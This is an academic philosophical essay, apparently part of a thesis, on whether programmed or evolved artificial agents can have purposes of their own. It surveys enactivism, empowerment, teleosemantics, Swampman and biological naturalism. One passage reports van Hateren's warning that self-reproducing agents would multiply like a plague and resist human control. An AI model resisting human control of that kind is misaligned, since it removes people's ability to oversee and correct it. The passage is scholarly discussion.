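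"The designer wrote the values" is a misleading summary of the enactive objection. Suppose that chemists assembled a bacterium from bottled ingredients, and it went on to feed, repair itself and divide like any other. Every detail would be designed, but by Di Paolo's standard its purposes would be its own as soon as it began to keep itself going. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that if a designer has fully specified a system's identity and the system cannot regenerate itself by its own actions, it can only follow the laws contained in its design. Unlike the forager, the chemists' bacterium can regenerate itself. Di Paolo and Iizuka therefore see no contradiction in an artificial agent with purposes of its own. The designer would provide the right materials and organisation for such an agent to form itself, but would not specify its goals.

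Designers can have less say in an agent's goals by relying more on artificial evolution. To keep a robot charged, a designer can write a rule that sends it to the green light when its battery is low, or breed new controllers from those whose robots stay charged. In the second case, the robots may find an energy source the designer never thought of.

Di Paolo and Iizuka think this is a step in the right direction but warn against expecting autonomy to appear if the process runs for long enough. They describe an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey in which a robot had to find a goal that it could not see from a distance. A light stood next to the goal in half the cases and far from it in the other half. A robot that visited the light early could learn which arrangement it was in and use the light as a guide from then on. When the experimenters rewarded only finding the goal, no learning evolved.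 The robots settled on a fixed strategy, such as always going left, and found the goal half the time. Averaged over all the trials, the light carried no information about where the goal was, so the safest strategy was to ignore it.

Learning evolved only after the experimenters gave extra rewards for approaching the light in the early generations and later withdrew them. Di Paolo and Iizuka call it an apparent paradox of artificial autonomy that the system should build more of itself, yet the designer has to be more intelligently involved in setting up the process. The designer also still has a role in the values under artificial evolution, because someone decides that robots that find the goal will be copied, whereas a bacterium that fails to find glucose starves regardless of what anyone decides.

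### What is wrong with a box that sets the goals

Di Paolo and Iizuka think that adding a part for choosing goals would not let a robot choose its own, and they built a simulated agent with such a part to show why. The agent moves left and right while shapes fall towards it. Artificial evolution trained it to respond to an outside signal, catching circles and avoiding diamonds when the signal was 0 and doing the reverse when it was 1. The best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time.

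They then replaced the outside signal with a circuit of two artificial neurons inside the agent. The circuit's activity rises and falls by itself until a shape comes into view, then locks into a high or low value depending on where it is in its cycle. This value determines which shape the agent should catch. The agent therefore approaches the same circle on some occasions and avoids it on others, which might look capricious to an observer. The choice depends partly on the agent's internal state and partly on what it sees.

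Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that the agent sets its own goals in any serious sense. The circuit could just as well send its instructions by remote control from another room. A module has replaced the human controller, but the rest of the agent still follows instructions. They say the same would be true of more sophisticated versions in which the module would be hard to identify. In their view, autonomy depends on how the whole system is organised, so a designer cannot add it as one more function.

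The comparison with another room does not prove this by itself. If a surgeon could move a person's hypothalamus into the next room and connect it to the body with very long nerves and blood vessels, it would still be that person's hypothalamus, and the temperature it maintained would still be theirs. The difference seems to be that the hypothalamus would die without the body and the body would soon be in trouble without the hypothalamus, whereas the two-neuron circuit and the agent can each exist without the other. If so, the problem is the lack of mutual dependence, and a module that was part of a precarious whole might be harmless.

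The same criticism applies to a value system, a part of a robot that marks events as good or bad so that the other parts can learn from them. Researchers in embodied AI, who try to ground a robot's intelligence in its body and surroundings instead of in stored symbols, adopted value systems as a design principle. MAI's Arbiter and Value-assigner do the same job by turning changes in energy into a signal for the whole network. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) argue against putting value in a separate part. They hold that a situation's value lies in how it affects the continued existence of a precarious, self-sustaining system, and that no single component could contain this value.

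In practice, the signal from a fixed component of a value system has the right meaning only while everything around that component stays as the designer expected. In Perdijk's example, a hardware change shifts MAI's ideal energy range. MAI could not detect that its sensors were now misleading it, because its only standard for good and bad is the signal that has gone wrong.

Animals also have fixed signals that can go wrong, as when a rat finds saccharin rewarding. This is a mistake regardless of anyone's intentions, because the rat's body needs sugar or something like it, and saccharin does not provide it. In the simulated MAI, the designer supplies both the signal and the standard for judging it. Built-in likes and dislikes in animals therefore do not refute the enactive criticism, but they suggest that critics should object less to the built-in signal than to the lack of a body whose needs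 the signal could fail to match.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turn the criticism into requirements for building agents. They object that embodied AI lets a designer supply the values from outside, so a robot's surroundings matter to the designer but not to the robot. They therefore require an agent to generate its own identity at some level of description. It must also be adaptive, which means actively regulating its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its survival. The forager might count as adaptive, since it learns to keep away from zero energy. But the designer chose that limit, and the forager's actions play no part in producing the forager itself.

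### The robot whose sensors were swapped

Di Paolo's best-known experiment, from 2000, shows how much a designer can achieve without a value system. Artificial evolution selected a simulated robot's neural network both for steering towards lamps, using light sensors, and for keeping its neurons' firing rates within set limits. A neuron's connections changed only while its firing rate was outside those limits.

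Di Paolo then inverted the robot's visual field by swapping its left and right sensors. At first the robot turned away from the lights. Its neurons went outside their limits, the connections changed, and in time the neurons became stable again. By then the robot was approaching lights again, although its sensors had never been swapped while it was evolving.

The recovery depended on evolution having linked the two things it selected for, stable neurons and movement toward lights. In a robot with this link, swapping the sensors disturbs both the neurons and the steering, and the neurons stabilize only when the robot is approaching lights again. Di Paolo and Iizuka report that only some of the evolved agents had this link. An agent without it could have regained its internal stability while moving away from the lights.

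Di Paolo took the principle from Ashby's homeostat, which also changed its connections until its variables came back within limits. The homeostat's stability served no further purpose, but in Di Paolo's robot it produced useful behaviour in a situation that nobody had prepared the robot for. No component of the robot represented lights as good, so the experiment is fair evidence that a robot can recover a goal-directed behaviour without a module that evaluates its actions.

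Di Paolo still made many of the choices for the robot, including the limits for the firing rates and the goal of approaching lights. When a neuron stayed outside its limits for too long, the only consequence was that its connections kept changing. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that if a robot's design comes from outside, including the ways in which it can change, its goals are the designer's and not its own. They present their work as a model that can help explain autonomy without being autonomous, just as a model of a storm can help explain storms without being a storm.

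They also describe a later robot, by Iizuka and Di Paolo, which they offer as a better approach than the capricious agent. It can approach two kinds of light, A or B. Each neuron has two permitted ranges, one for approaching A and one for approaching B. While its neurons stay in one set of ranges, the robot should keep to that kind of light and ignore the other. If something disturbs the neurons enough, the connections start to change, and the robot may settle into the other set and switch lights. Its preference lasts for some time but isn't permanent, and it isn't located in any one part of the network. But the designers fixed both sets of ranges and chose both kinds of light, so the robot can only choose between two goals they gave it.

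Neither robot produces itself, so neither tests the central enactive claim that an agent must produce itself under precarious conditions to have purposes of its own. The robots' successes therefore cannot confirm the claim, and their designers' concessions follow from it. The experiments do support the more modest idea that a designer should build values into the way a whole system works instead of into a separate part.

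### A value that mentions no task

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, reply that a designer can give an agent a value that is general enough to avoid these criticisms. The value is empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent could have over what it will sense next. In symbols, the empowerment of an agent in state $s_t$ is

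$$E(s_t)=\max_{p(a_t)} I(S_{t+1};A_t).$$

Here $A_t$ is the agent's action and $S_{t+1}$ is what its sensors register afterwards. $I$ is the mutual information between them, the number of bits of information the action gives about the next sensor reading. The formula takes the maximum of $I$ over all ways of choosing actions, so it measures what the agent could do rather than what it does.

Suppose a robot can move north, south, east or west and always senses exactly where it is. In the middle of a room, its four moves lead to four different readings, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. In the north-east corner, moving north or east leaves it where it was, so only three readings are possible and its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, about 1.6 bits. If someone switches it off, its actions make no difference and its empowerment is zero. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore leave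 the corner without having been given any rule about corners.

Guckelsberger and Salge claim that zero empowerment marks the limit of an agent's survival better than zero energy does, since someone can switch off a robot whose battery is full. They also see something close to self-production in empowerment, because an agent needs some influence over its world to preserve that influence. The same measure makes the agent adaptive. On a narrow bridge in a strong wind, an agent that cannot be slightly damaged can still recognise that the edge is worse than the middle, because from there it is more likely to end up somewhere it can do nothing. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximised empowerment sustained themselves although energy was scarce.

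Empowerment answers part of the criticism of value systems. If a robot's motors or sensors change, the agent can recalculate what its actions can do, so its standard changes with its body. MAI's fixed sensors could not adapt in this way.

The measure gives some odd results as a substitute for survival, though. If each move uses one unit of the robot's energy, its next move offers the same four outcomes with two units left as with a hundred. The formula above would reflect the danger only at the very end, and a designer who wanted an earlier warning would have to make the robot calculate several moves ahead. Zero empowerment is also a doubtful sign of death. A patient under general anaesthetic can't act or sense anything for an hour, but the patient's cells keep repairing themselves.

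Guckelsberger and Salge concede the larger difficulty, which is that maximising empowerment does not make an agent precarious. It can only help an agent maintain a precarious existence it already has, and they assume that the agent has somehow acquired its own boundary. They call empowerment "sufficiently intrinsic" because it refers only to the agent's own actions and sensors. No task appears in the formula, so the designer does not have to choose set points, but a designer still has to decide that the agent should prefer more empowerment to less. In the terms used for the forager, the valuation rule is still the designer's.

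### Whether an imposed start could become the agent's own

In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, the philosopher Sims (2022) agrees with the enactivists about present machines but is more hopeful about what a programmed agent might become. He begins with a program that can recognise threatening dogs in pictures 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one. It performs its designer's task well but lacks what he calls self-concern, a system's tendency to respond to disturbances by bringing about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance. Self-concern in this sense doesn't require consciousness or thoughts about oneself, and Sims finds it in bacteria.

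He gives three conditions that are necessary for self-concern in organisms, though he does not claim that they are sufficient:

- The organism takes in energy from its surroundings and controls how it uses that energy to maintain and produce itself.
- The parts of its body that meet the outside world carry information about the organism as well as about the world. Strong pressure on a cell's membrane, for instance, is also a sign that the membrane may tear.
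- The smaller living parts and the whole share a common fate. If all the cells in a person's body began competing with one another for resources tomorrow, each cell might still have self-concern, but the person would not.

Sims's condition about energy brings him close to Di Paolo. He says that an agent that doesn't need to take in energy to maintain and produce itself lacks even basic concern, and its behaviour is not really its own. The forager fails this test because its energy is a number that goes down, and it doesn't use that energy to make or repair any part of itself.

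Sims nevertheless allows a designer to start with imposed tasks. He proposes building a small system inside a larger one and programming each to support the other, while the larger system has to find energy for both. As the two interact, the combined system might eventually replace the designer's tasks with ones it discovered for itself. A more concrete possibility is a robot powered by a microbial fuel cell, in which bacteria digest nutrients and pass electrons to an electrode. If the robot moves to places where the bacteria can feed, they stay alive and keep it powered. Sims suggests that self-concern in the bacteria might give rise to self-concern in the whole machine.

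The bacteria have a stake in finding food whatever the robot is like, but it is harder to say whether the robot shares that stake. If the bacteria die, the robot stops moving, but its frame and wiring stay as they were until someone puts in a new colony. The bacteria therefore share a common fate with the robot's movement, but hardly with its body. Sims himself says that a machine that does not wear out, at least over short periods, does not need to produce itself.

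For agents that regulate programmed variables, such as those of Keramati and Gutkin, Sims thinks the question of ownership depends on whether they can go beyond the values their designers first gave them. An agent might learn from real threats which states it needs to stay in, and revise its targets accordingly. This answer is attractive but incomplete. People often come to care for their own reasons about things their parents once made them do, but a program that changed its set points at random would also go beyond its designer's values without making the new ones its own. The revision has to be an improvement by some standard. If the designer supplied that standard too, the same objection applies to it. If the standard is the agent's own continued existence, that existence has to depend on what the agent does. A value also doesn't have to be open to revision to be one's own, since nobody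 can revise their need for water.

Values might also come from habits. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, discuss the proposal that artificial agents could have sensorimotor autonomy, meaning stable, self-sustaining patterns of sensing and acting. Di Paolo considers whether habits might be a form of autonomous identity beyond the organism's own, and Di Paolo and Iizuka suggest that artificial autonomy may be possible without a fully self-producing machine. A habit resembles an organism in some respects, since it lasts only while the agent keeps exercising it, and each exercise makes the next more likely. If the forager developed a self-sustaining way of moving around its world, the designer would not have written that habit, and interruptions could count as bad for the habit.

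This would considerably weaken the requirement for self-production, and with it the enactive case against programmed agents. But what helps a habit persist can harm the agent that has it, as with smoking. Di Paolo and Iizuka point out that robots evolved to seek a target tend to stay near it afterwards, which they call almost pathological. To call a habit harmful, we have to refer to some other interest of the agent. Smoking damages the smoker's body, but the forager has only its programmed energy and temperature, so any judgement that its habit was bad for it would still depend on numbers its designer chose.

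## The objection that only a history of selection gives real purposes

On the enactive view, the first living cell already had something at stake, although it had no ancestors. Many philosophers of biology would say its parts did not yet have purposes. They think a part of an animal is for something only because earlier parts of the same type did that thing, and selection kept them because of it. The forager's program has a part that registers low energy as bad, which I will call its hunger signal. If these philosophers are right, this signal lacks the purpose that a baby's hunger has, however well it works.

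### What an octopus's colours are for

The pineal gland secretes the hormone melatonin. If an injury stops someone's gland from doing this, secreting melatonin is still the gland's purpose, so a theory of purposes can't just describe what a part does now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives this example and explains that theorists usually look to the past instead. A part's selected function is the past effect that explains why selection kept parts of that type. Karen Neander defines it as whatever earlier parts of the type did that helped the animal's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused selection to favour the genes behind the part. The injured gland is for secreting melatonin because earlier glands were selected for secreting it.

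Ruth Millikan, who did much to develop this approach, saw that selection can't have acted on each useful thing separately. An octopus may produce a camouflage pattern that no octopus has produced before, but selection favoured the mechanism that makes the patterns because it hid earlier octopuses. Millikan says the mechanism has a direct proper function and the new pattern has a derived one, which it gets from the mechanism. When the octopus is on a particular patch of sand, the pattern's function is to match that patch. A new thing can therefore have a purpose if something with a history of selection produced it.

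Artefacts usually have derived purposes. Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, gives the example of a watch, which is for telling time because watchmakers intend it to be. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, notes that a knife can get its purpose from its user as well as its maker.

Intentions can't explain every purpose, though, because an intention is already about something. The chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) describes the regress that follows. If a sentence has a meaning only because people's thoughts interpret it, and those thoughts have meanings only because of further thoughts, the explanation never ends. Natural selection offers a way to end the regress because, as Dennett argued, it can favour an effect without intending anything.

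The number 100 in the forager's program is new, like the octopus's pattern, and the designer who typed it is a product of evolution. By Millikan's reasoning, the number might get a function from whatever in the designer's brain produces her intentions. But the octopus's pattern serves the octopus by hiding it, while the number serves the designer's goal, which might be finishing a thesis. Its purpose is therefore still derived in the ordinary sense. If she had typed 10 by mistake, nothing in the forager's past would make 10 the wrong number. It would be wrong only because she meant to type something else, or because of some standard that doesn't depend on history.

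### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that shows a drawback of requiring a history. By coincidence, particles come together in a swamp to form an exact physical copy of Davidson. This copy, Swampman, goes home, and Davidson's friends and family notice no difference. Davidson presented the case as a problem for his own theory of thought, which required a history, though not one of selection.

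If purposes require selection, Swampman's heart pumps blood but isn't for pumping blood. When his blood sugar falls he goes to the kitchen and eats, as Davidson would have, but his hunger isn't for getting food. According to the standard theories that explain thought in terms of selected functions, he has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this hard to accept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Neander argued that our intuitions mislead us here, because in nature everything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection. We are so used to this that we also see purposes in an imaginary case where there are none. She and Millikan also compared purposes with water. Water is H₂O, so there couldn't be water that wasn't H₂O, though in 1700 it was natural to think there could. If having thoughts is similarly a matter of having the right history, a Swampman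 with thoughts is impossible, however easily we imagine one. David Papineau makes the weaker claim that the theory describes what thoughts are in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with thoughts would not refute it.

The comparison with water explains how the intuition about Swampman could be wrong, but doesn't show that the intuition is wrong. Chemists found out what water is by examining it. Examining animals hasn't settled whether a history of selection or a present organisation makes something a purpose, because every animal examined so far has both.

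Feelings make the case harder. If what someone feels depends only on the present state of their body, Swampman feels hungry, and it would be odd to say that his hunger isn't directed at food. Fred Dretske denied that feelings depend only on the body's present state. Neander and Papineau instead allow that a being could be conscious without any states that are about anything.

Some philosophers accept the verdict, at least for Swampman's first moments. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Swampman might also need only a short history. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, suggests that his thoughts would soon gain meaning as his brain adjusted them to fit what he saw around him.

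Nguyen offers a more realistic example, a living cell that he expects chemists eventually to build from non-living molecules. By 2016 Steen Rasmussen's team had made containers that took in material, grew and divided, but had not yet made DNA that copied itself inside them. Nguyen calls the first complete cell Eve. Part of Eve takes in resources and uses them for growth and repair, and Eve would die without that part. The part seems to be for metabolism, yet Eve has no parents and no history of selection.

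A critic might answer that this part gets its function from the chemists' intentions, as a watch gets its function from its maker's. Nguyen therefore imagines a chemist called Alice, who hits her head and comes to believe that the part that carries out metabolism stores information. She still remembers how to arrange the molecules and builds an exact duplicate of Eve. Nobody intended this part of the duplicate to carry out metabolism, but Nguyen thinks metabolism is still its function.

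Those who think functions require a history of selection can deny that Eve's parts have functions, as they do with Swampman's. I find that less convincing for Eve, because biologists would presumably study Eve's metabolism as they study any other cell's, and would call it faulty if it stopped working. But Eve's case gives little support to the claim that the forager has purposes. If Eve's parts have functions without a history of selection, they seem to have them because they keep a living thing alive, and the forager is not alive in that sense.

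### Does testing or training count as selection?

A designer could try to give the forager the missing history. Suppose she writes ten foragers with set points from 10 to 100. If she reads the code and picks the one she expects to last longest, its set point is in use because of her prediction, not because of anything the forager has done. If she instead runs all ten for a week and keeps the one that lasts longest, its set point is in use because of what that forager did.

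Neander's definition would still exclude this set point, since the forager has no genes or ancestors. Justin Garson, another philosopher of biology, counts it as selection when some things last and others don't, even if nothing is copied, so the winning set point might have a selected function on his view. If the designer then bred from the winners, as farmers do, the case would look much more like biology.

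However, a loose notion of selection can assign purposes to things that have none. Christopher Boorse gave the example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak persists because of its effects, but poisoning people isn't its purpose. Mark Bedau imagined crystals undergoing natural selection in a lifeless world. In Nguyen's view, nothing in that world has a purpose.

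A neural network usually learns by gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error, works out which small change to the connections would reduce it fastest, makes that change and repeats. Like most machine learning, this doesn't involve a contest between rivals. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) considers the objection that gradient descent can't be selection, because the error steers the changes, whereas mutations are random. It answers that counting steered searches as selection does little harm. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also treats training as artificial selection, which gives a network's connections the function of reducing error.

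Butlin argues that learning from feedback, even if it isn't selection in the strict sense, resembles natural selection in the respect that matters, because both preserve features for their effects. A network's connections can therefore have functions. He thinks that having a goal also requires being able to learn to do one thing for the sake of another, as a system trained by reinforcement learning can. AlexNet, an image classifier that learned to label pictures by being given the correct answers, has a function but can't learn in this way, because its answers never affect which picture comes next.

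His main example is a method called Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, the program moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the new state.

Suppose the forager's temperature is right, its energy is 60 and a meal is a short walk away. The walk uses 5 units of energy, so drive rises from 40 to 45 and the reward is −5. The meal adds 40 units, so drive falls from 45 to 5 and the reward is 40. The forager starts by valuing both actions at zero and, for simplicity, replaces each old estimate with the new one. After one trip it values walking at −5 and eating at 40. On the second trip, with $\gamma$ at 0.9, the value of walking becomes $-5+0.9\times40=31$. The forager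 now walks because walking led to food, which on Butlin's account makes its walking an action with a goal.

On this account, robots that behave alike can differ in whether they have goals. A robot programmed to move efficiently through a particular maze has no goal, because it hasn't learned anything. Neither does a planner whose programmer supplied its model of the world. A trained forager keeps its goals after its designer stops it from learning. But a second network trained to copy the forager's choices from a list of correct answers would have no goals, even though it would head for food in all the same situations. The copy resembles Swampman, and people who doubt the verdict on Swampman will probably doubt this one too.

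Like Dretske's rule about learning, this gives a history only to what the forager learned, not to its set points or valuation rule. Butlin says learning itself always originates in either natural selection or intelligent design. The forager's originates in design, so his account supports the claim that the forager acquires goals, but not the claim that its hunger signal has a selected function.

Nicholas Shea's theory of representation might explain how the hunger signal could have a function. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists three processes that Shea thinks can give a feature a function: natural selection, learning from feedback, and the feature's contribution to the persistence of the system that has it. If the hunger signal led the forager to food yesterday, that is part of why both are still running today.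 The signal could then have a history of its own within a single lifetime.

*Teleosemantics and the free energy principle* similarly claims that any system gains a proper function by keeping itself in a steady state, away from physical equilibrium, through active inference. Roughly, active inference means acting so that what the system senses fits what it expects. Both proposals depend on the system really keeping itself going, and it is doubtful that a simulated forager does.

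Recent arguments about language models raise the separate problem of where the feedback comes from. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that training can give a model's internal states functions that involve the world, even without a body. It says that fine-tuning on people's preferences can do this, as can training on text alone in limited domains. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, replies that theories based on selected functions succeeded when applied to animals that selection had shaped for feeding and fleeing, whereas training shapes language models to produce adequate language, so their connection to the world derives from human raters. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that states in a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. *Doing without etiological functions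 in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects the reliance on history altogether.

The forager's training is at least about feeding. Cojocariu's objection applies less directly here, because no rater has to judge whether a meal was good for the forager. But the designer wrote the formula that determines whether a meal counts as good, so human wishes still influence the training at an earlier stage.

### Van Hateren's missing loop

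Van Hateren (2015) proposes a more demanding theory in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*. He asks how grounding is possible, meaning how an internal state can refer to something for the agent itself, without a person interpreting it. He thinks organisms achieve grounding through two linked processes, and that standard evolutionary robotics copies only one of them.

The first process is ordinary Darwinian reproduction. Each organism has a true fitness, $f_{\text{true}}$, which is its current expected rate of producing offspring. This rate falls when food is scarce, recovers when food is plentiful and becomes zero at death. The organism cannot measure it directly, because it depends on a great many facts about the organism's body and surroundings.

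The second process depends on the organism's own estimate of its fitness, $f_{\text{est}}$. Van Hateren doesn't think that this is a number stored in one place. It is spread through the organism's physiology, and it controls how much the organism changes at random, either by learning during its lifetime or by mutation across generations:

$$\text{variance of random change}\ \sim\ \frac{1}{f_{\text{est}}}.$$

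If the estimate drops from 2 to 0.25, a strict version of this rule makes the variance eight times as large. An organism that is doing well stays close to what works, while one that is doing badly changes a lot, because staying as it is would probably lead to death or extinction. Most of these changes make things worse, which lowers the estimate and produces still more change. When a change helps, the estimate rises and the organism changes less. The loop applies only to changes whose effects the organism can't foresee, so an organism that already knows where the food is should go straight there.

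Random change usually fails, so the strategy works only if a rare success brings a large gain, which reproduction provides. Suppose ten organisms each start a lineage that averages 0.9 offspring per parent. After ten generations, the lineages together have only three or four members. Now suppose all ten change at random instead. Nine die out, but one starts leaving two offspring per parent and has about a thousand descendants by the tenth generation. Van Hateren reports that the process also works in evolutionary simulations.

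He argues that $f_{\text{est}}$ is about $f_{\text{true}}$. Selection keeps the two close, because organisms with poor estimates tend to die out. But the organism produces its estimate through its own internal processes, so the estimate can be wrong. It may leave out something important or include something irrelevant. The estimate's components inherit their reference from the whole. For example, a state that signals "danger" refers to whatever lowers the expected rate of reproduction, even when the danger is imaginary. The organism's ultimate goal is to increase $f_{\text{est}}$, and it can drop any more specific goal that stops serving that one.

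In typical evolutionary robotics, the experimenter copies, say, the fastest robots, but none of them has an internal estimate of its fitness that controls how much it changes. Van Hateren says that the robots' goals remain "parasitic on human goals and symbols". The forager doesn't even reproduce, so by his definition its true fitness is zero however well it performs.

A designer could make the forager's behaviour more random as its drive rises. Ashby's homeostat already did something like this, trying new connections only when a magnet had swung too far. Van Hateren considers replacing the fitness estimate with an estimate of success at some other goal, $g_{\text{est}}$, and one simulation shows that this can work. But successful agents would still have to multiply, either by themselves or with human help. If they multiplied by themselves, success at the assigned goal would generally differ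 from success at reproducing, so $g_{\text{est}}$ would no longer be about fitness. Selection would also favour agents whose $g_{\text{est}}$ came closer to estimating fitness, so it would gradually turn back into a fitness estimate unless the designer could shield it from change.

The simulations are reasonable evidence that such a loop can help agents reproduce, but they don't show that it produces reference. That claim depends on van Hateren's argument about what it takes for one thing to be about another. Someone who thinks a thermometer reading can't refer to anything for the thermometer may ask why adding random change and offspring would change this. Van Hateren answers that the agent constructs the estimate itself and can get it wrong, which is at least more than a thermometer does.

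Van Hateren doesn't recommend building the full version, although on his theory it is the most reliable way to give agents goals of their own. Its designer would have to create agents that gather their own materials, copy themselves and keep evolving indefinitely. If this worked, their numbers would sometimes grow exponentially, which he calls a plague, and they would compete with living things, including people. Their goal of fast reproduction would be independent of human goals and would probably conflict with them. People control the breeding of farm animals, but he expects that agents intelligent enough to reason with symbols would resist such control, and thinks enforcing it would presumably be unethical.

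### Evolution without an account of the agent

Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that evolution might explain where goals and rewards come from without explaining what makes something an agent. The three "dogmas", which come from a 2024 paper by David Abel and colleagues, are that researchers define the environment carefully but neglect the agent, that they treat learning as a search for a solution, and that they assume a single reward number can express every goal.

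Hamidi and Deacon use evolution to rethink the second and third. They suggest that something like natural selection may take place inside a brain, where patterns of activity are copied, varied and kept according to how well they work. The immune system does something similar when it selects among cells that recognise different invaders. They admit that their proposed brain mechanisms are hypothetical. If the proposal is right, learning over a lifetime can include open-ended adaptation as well as a search for a known target. They compare gradient descent with Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which an objective guides change, and accept that both guided and Darwinian change can produce learning.

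Hamidi and Deacon point out that a bird can fly, see and hear well although evolution never rewarded these abilities separately. The only test was whether the bird survived long enough to reproduce. A single test can therefore produce many abilities if the process keeps generating new variants. They also speculate that selection inside the brain might supply new rewards during an animal's lifetime, in addition to those it inherits.

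They stop short of using evolution to define an agent. Evolution has no goals and, much as Di Paolo and Iizuka argued, it can't explain the self-maintaining systems that must exist before it can begin. They think an account of agency must start with an organism that uses energy and materials to keep itself away from thermodynamic equilibrium, which would mean its death. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for understanding human agency. They acknowledge that theories in which life began with self-copying molecules are more popular than the metabolism-first theories they prefer.

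*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes a similar point about meaning. Selection can explain why a state in a working organism represents food and not something else. It can't explain how organisms came to be organised to use such states, because the explanation assumes that organisation. Neither argument shows that selected functions are unreal, since a theory can correctly explain what a heart is for without explaining why there are animals with hearts.

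### What a defender of programming has to give up

If real purposes require a history of selection, Perdijk's comparison between MAI and a newborn fails at its most important point. A baby's first hunger has a selected function before the baby has learned anything, but MAI's first low-energy signal has none. A defender who accepts the requirement must concede this, and can then try to give the signal a history by breeding agents with different settings. That may work, but it would bring back the selection that the designer set out to replace.

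The other choice is to deny that real purposes need a history. Swampman and Eve make this reasonable, and some theorists of function already hold it. Gualtiero Piccinini, for example, explains a part's function as its regular contribution to an organism's goals, which include survival. A defender could extend this to the forager and say that its hunger signal is for getting energy because energy keeps the forager going. The defender would then have to show that the forager is more than a program in which a number stays above zero.

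## Whether death in a simulation is a real consequence

A critic can reply that the forager's designer invented both the danger and the harm, so she can hardly point to them as proof that the forager has something at stake. Perdijk anticipated this objection to MAI.

*Emotional Responses in Artificial Agent-Based Systems* (Gonçalves, 2014) describes a simulation to which the objection applies. Agents roam a grid of simulated plants and use one unit of energy with each step. When an agent's energy reaches zero, it dies, meaning the program removes it from the grid. The more sophisticated agents calculate a "desire to feed", which is the fraction of their energy store that is empty. An agent with one unit left stays where it is, because another step would kill it. A programmer decided how much energy a step uses and made removal the penalty for running out, though the agent's behaviour looks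 like sensible caution.

### A rainstorm that wets nobody

Searle made the best-known argument of this kind, although he was writing about minds. He thought that expecting a simulated mind to be conscious was as mistaken as expecting even a detailed simulation of a rainstorm to get anyone wet. He regarded consciousness as a biological process, like digestion or photosynthesis, and a simulation of photosynthesis doesn't produce sugar.

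The same seems to be true of the forager's hunger. When the forager starves, no physical resource runs short. The computer uses about as much electricity when the forager's energy is at 5 as when it is at 95.

Harnad (1994), in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering*, applies the argument to life itself by distinguishing synthetic life from virtual life. Synthetic life would consist of physical creatures built by people, perhaps from unusual materials, and Harnad sees no reason why they couldn't really be alive. Virtual life exists only as a program, and he thinks it can no more be alive than a virtual forest fire can be hot. Screens and heaters could give people the sensations of a fire, but they would not make the virtual fire real, and it could never spread to a real tree.

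Harnad's reason is that a program follows rules that depend only on the shapes of its symbols, while people supply the meanings. Suppose someone changed "energy" to "money", "temperature" to "popularity" and "meal" to "sale" in the forager's code. The program would run exactly as before, but people would now read it as a simulation of a shopkeeper trying not to go broke.

Chris Langton, who helped found the study of artificial life, once asked Harnad to imagine a computer that held a full description of the conditions in which life on Earth began. The computer would simulate evolution from there until it produced a simulated Harnad and a simulated Langton having that same conversation. Langton asked what could be missing, since every property of real life would have a counterpart in the program. Harnad accepted that such a program was possible in principle. But he answered that it would be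 like an extremely accurate book, which describes life only to someone who can interpret it, whereas the real biosphere is alive whether or not anyone interprets it.

The comparison with a book overlooks that a running program keeps changing the state of a physical machine, even when nobody is looking at the output. Harnad may be right that the forager doesn't starve, but whatever labels we use, a number falls as the program runs, and the program stops when that number reaches zero.

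### Seth's biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is the most prominent recent defender of Searle's view. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not think life has to be carbon-based, and he does not rule out building a conscious artefact, but he thinks it might have to be more like an organism than a conventional digital computer is.

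Part of Seth's case is that computation has limits. A digital computer carries out algorithms, but some biological functions, including digestion and metabolism, need particular materials as well as a particular pattern of steps. In his introduction to an interview with Seth, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Alex O'Connor argues that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. On Seth's account that would not be enough, because simulated metabolism lacks the materials that real metabolism needs.

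Seth also notes that an algorithm depends on the order of its steps, not on how long they take. If the forager's designer pauses the program when energy is at 3 and resumes it a year later, energy is still at 3, whereas a starving mouse would die in that time. But clinics keep human embryos frozen for much longer than a year, so being able to pause something doesn't show that it isn't alive.

Several replies dispute Seth's conclusion about consciousness. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines two systems that are equally good at learning, language, cooperation and long-term planning. He allows that only one of them might be conscious, but thinks biological naturalists have to show this. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. *Diverse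 Intelligence* mentions hybrids of evolved and engineered material as one reason to doubt that anyone can draw a convincing line between things that could be conscious and things that couldn't.

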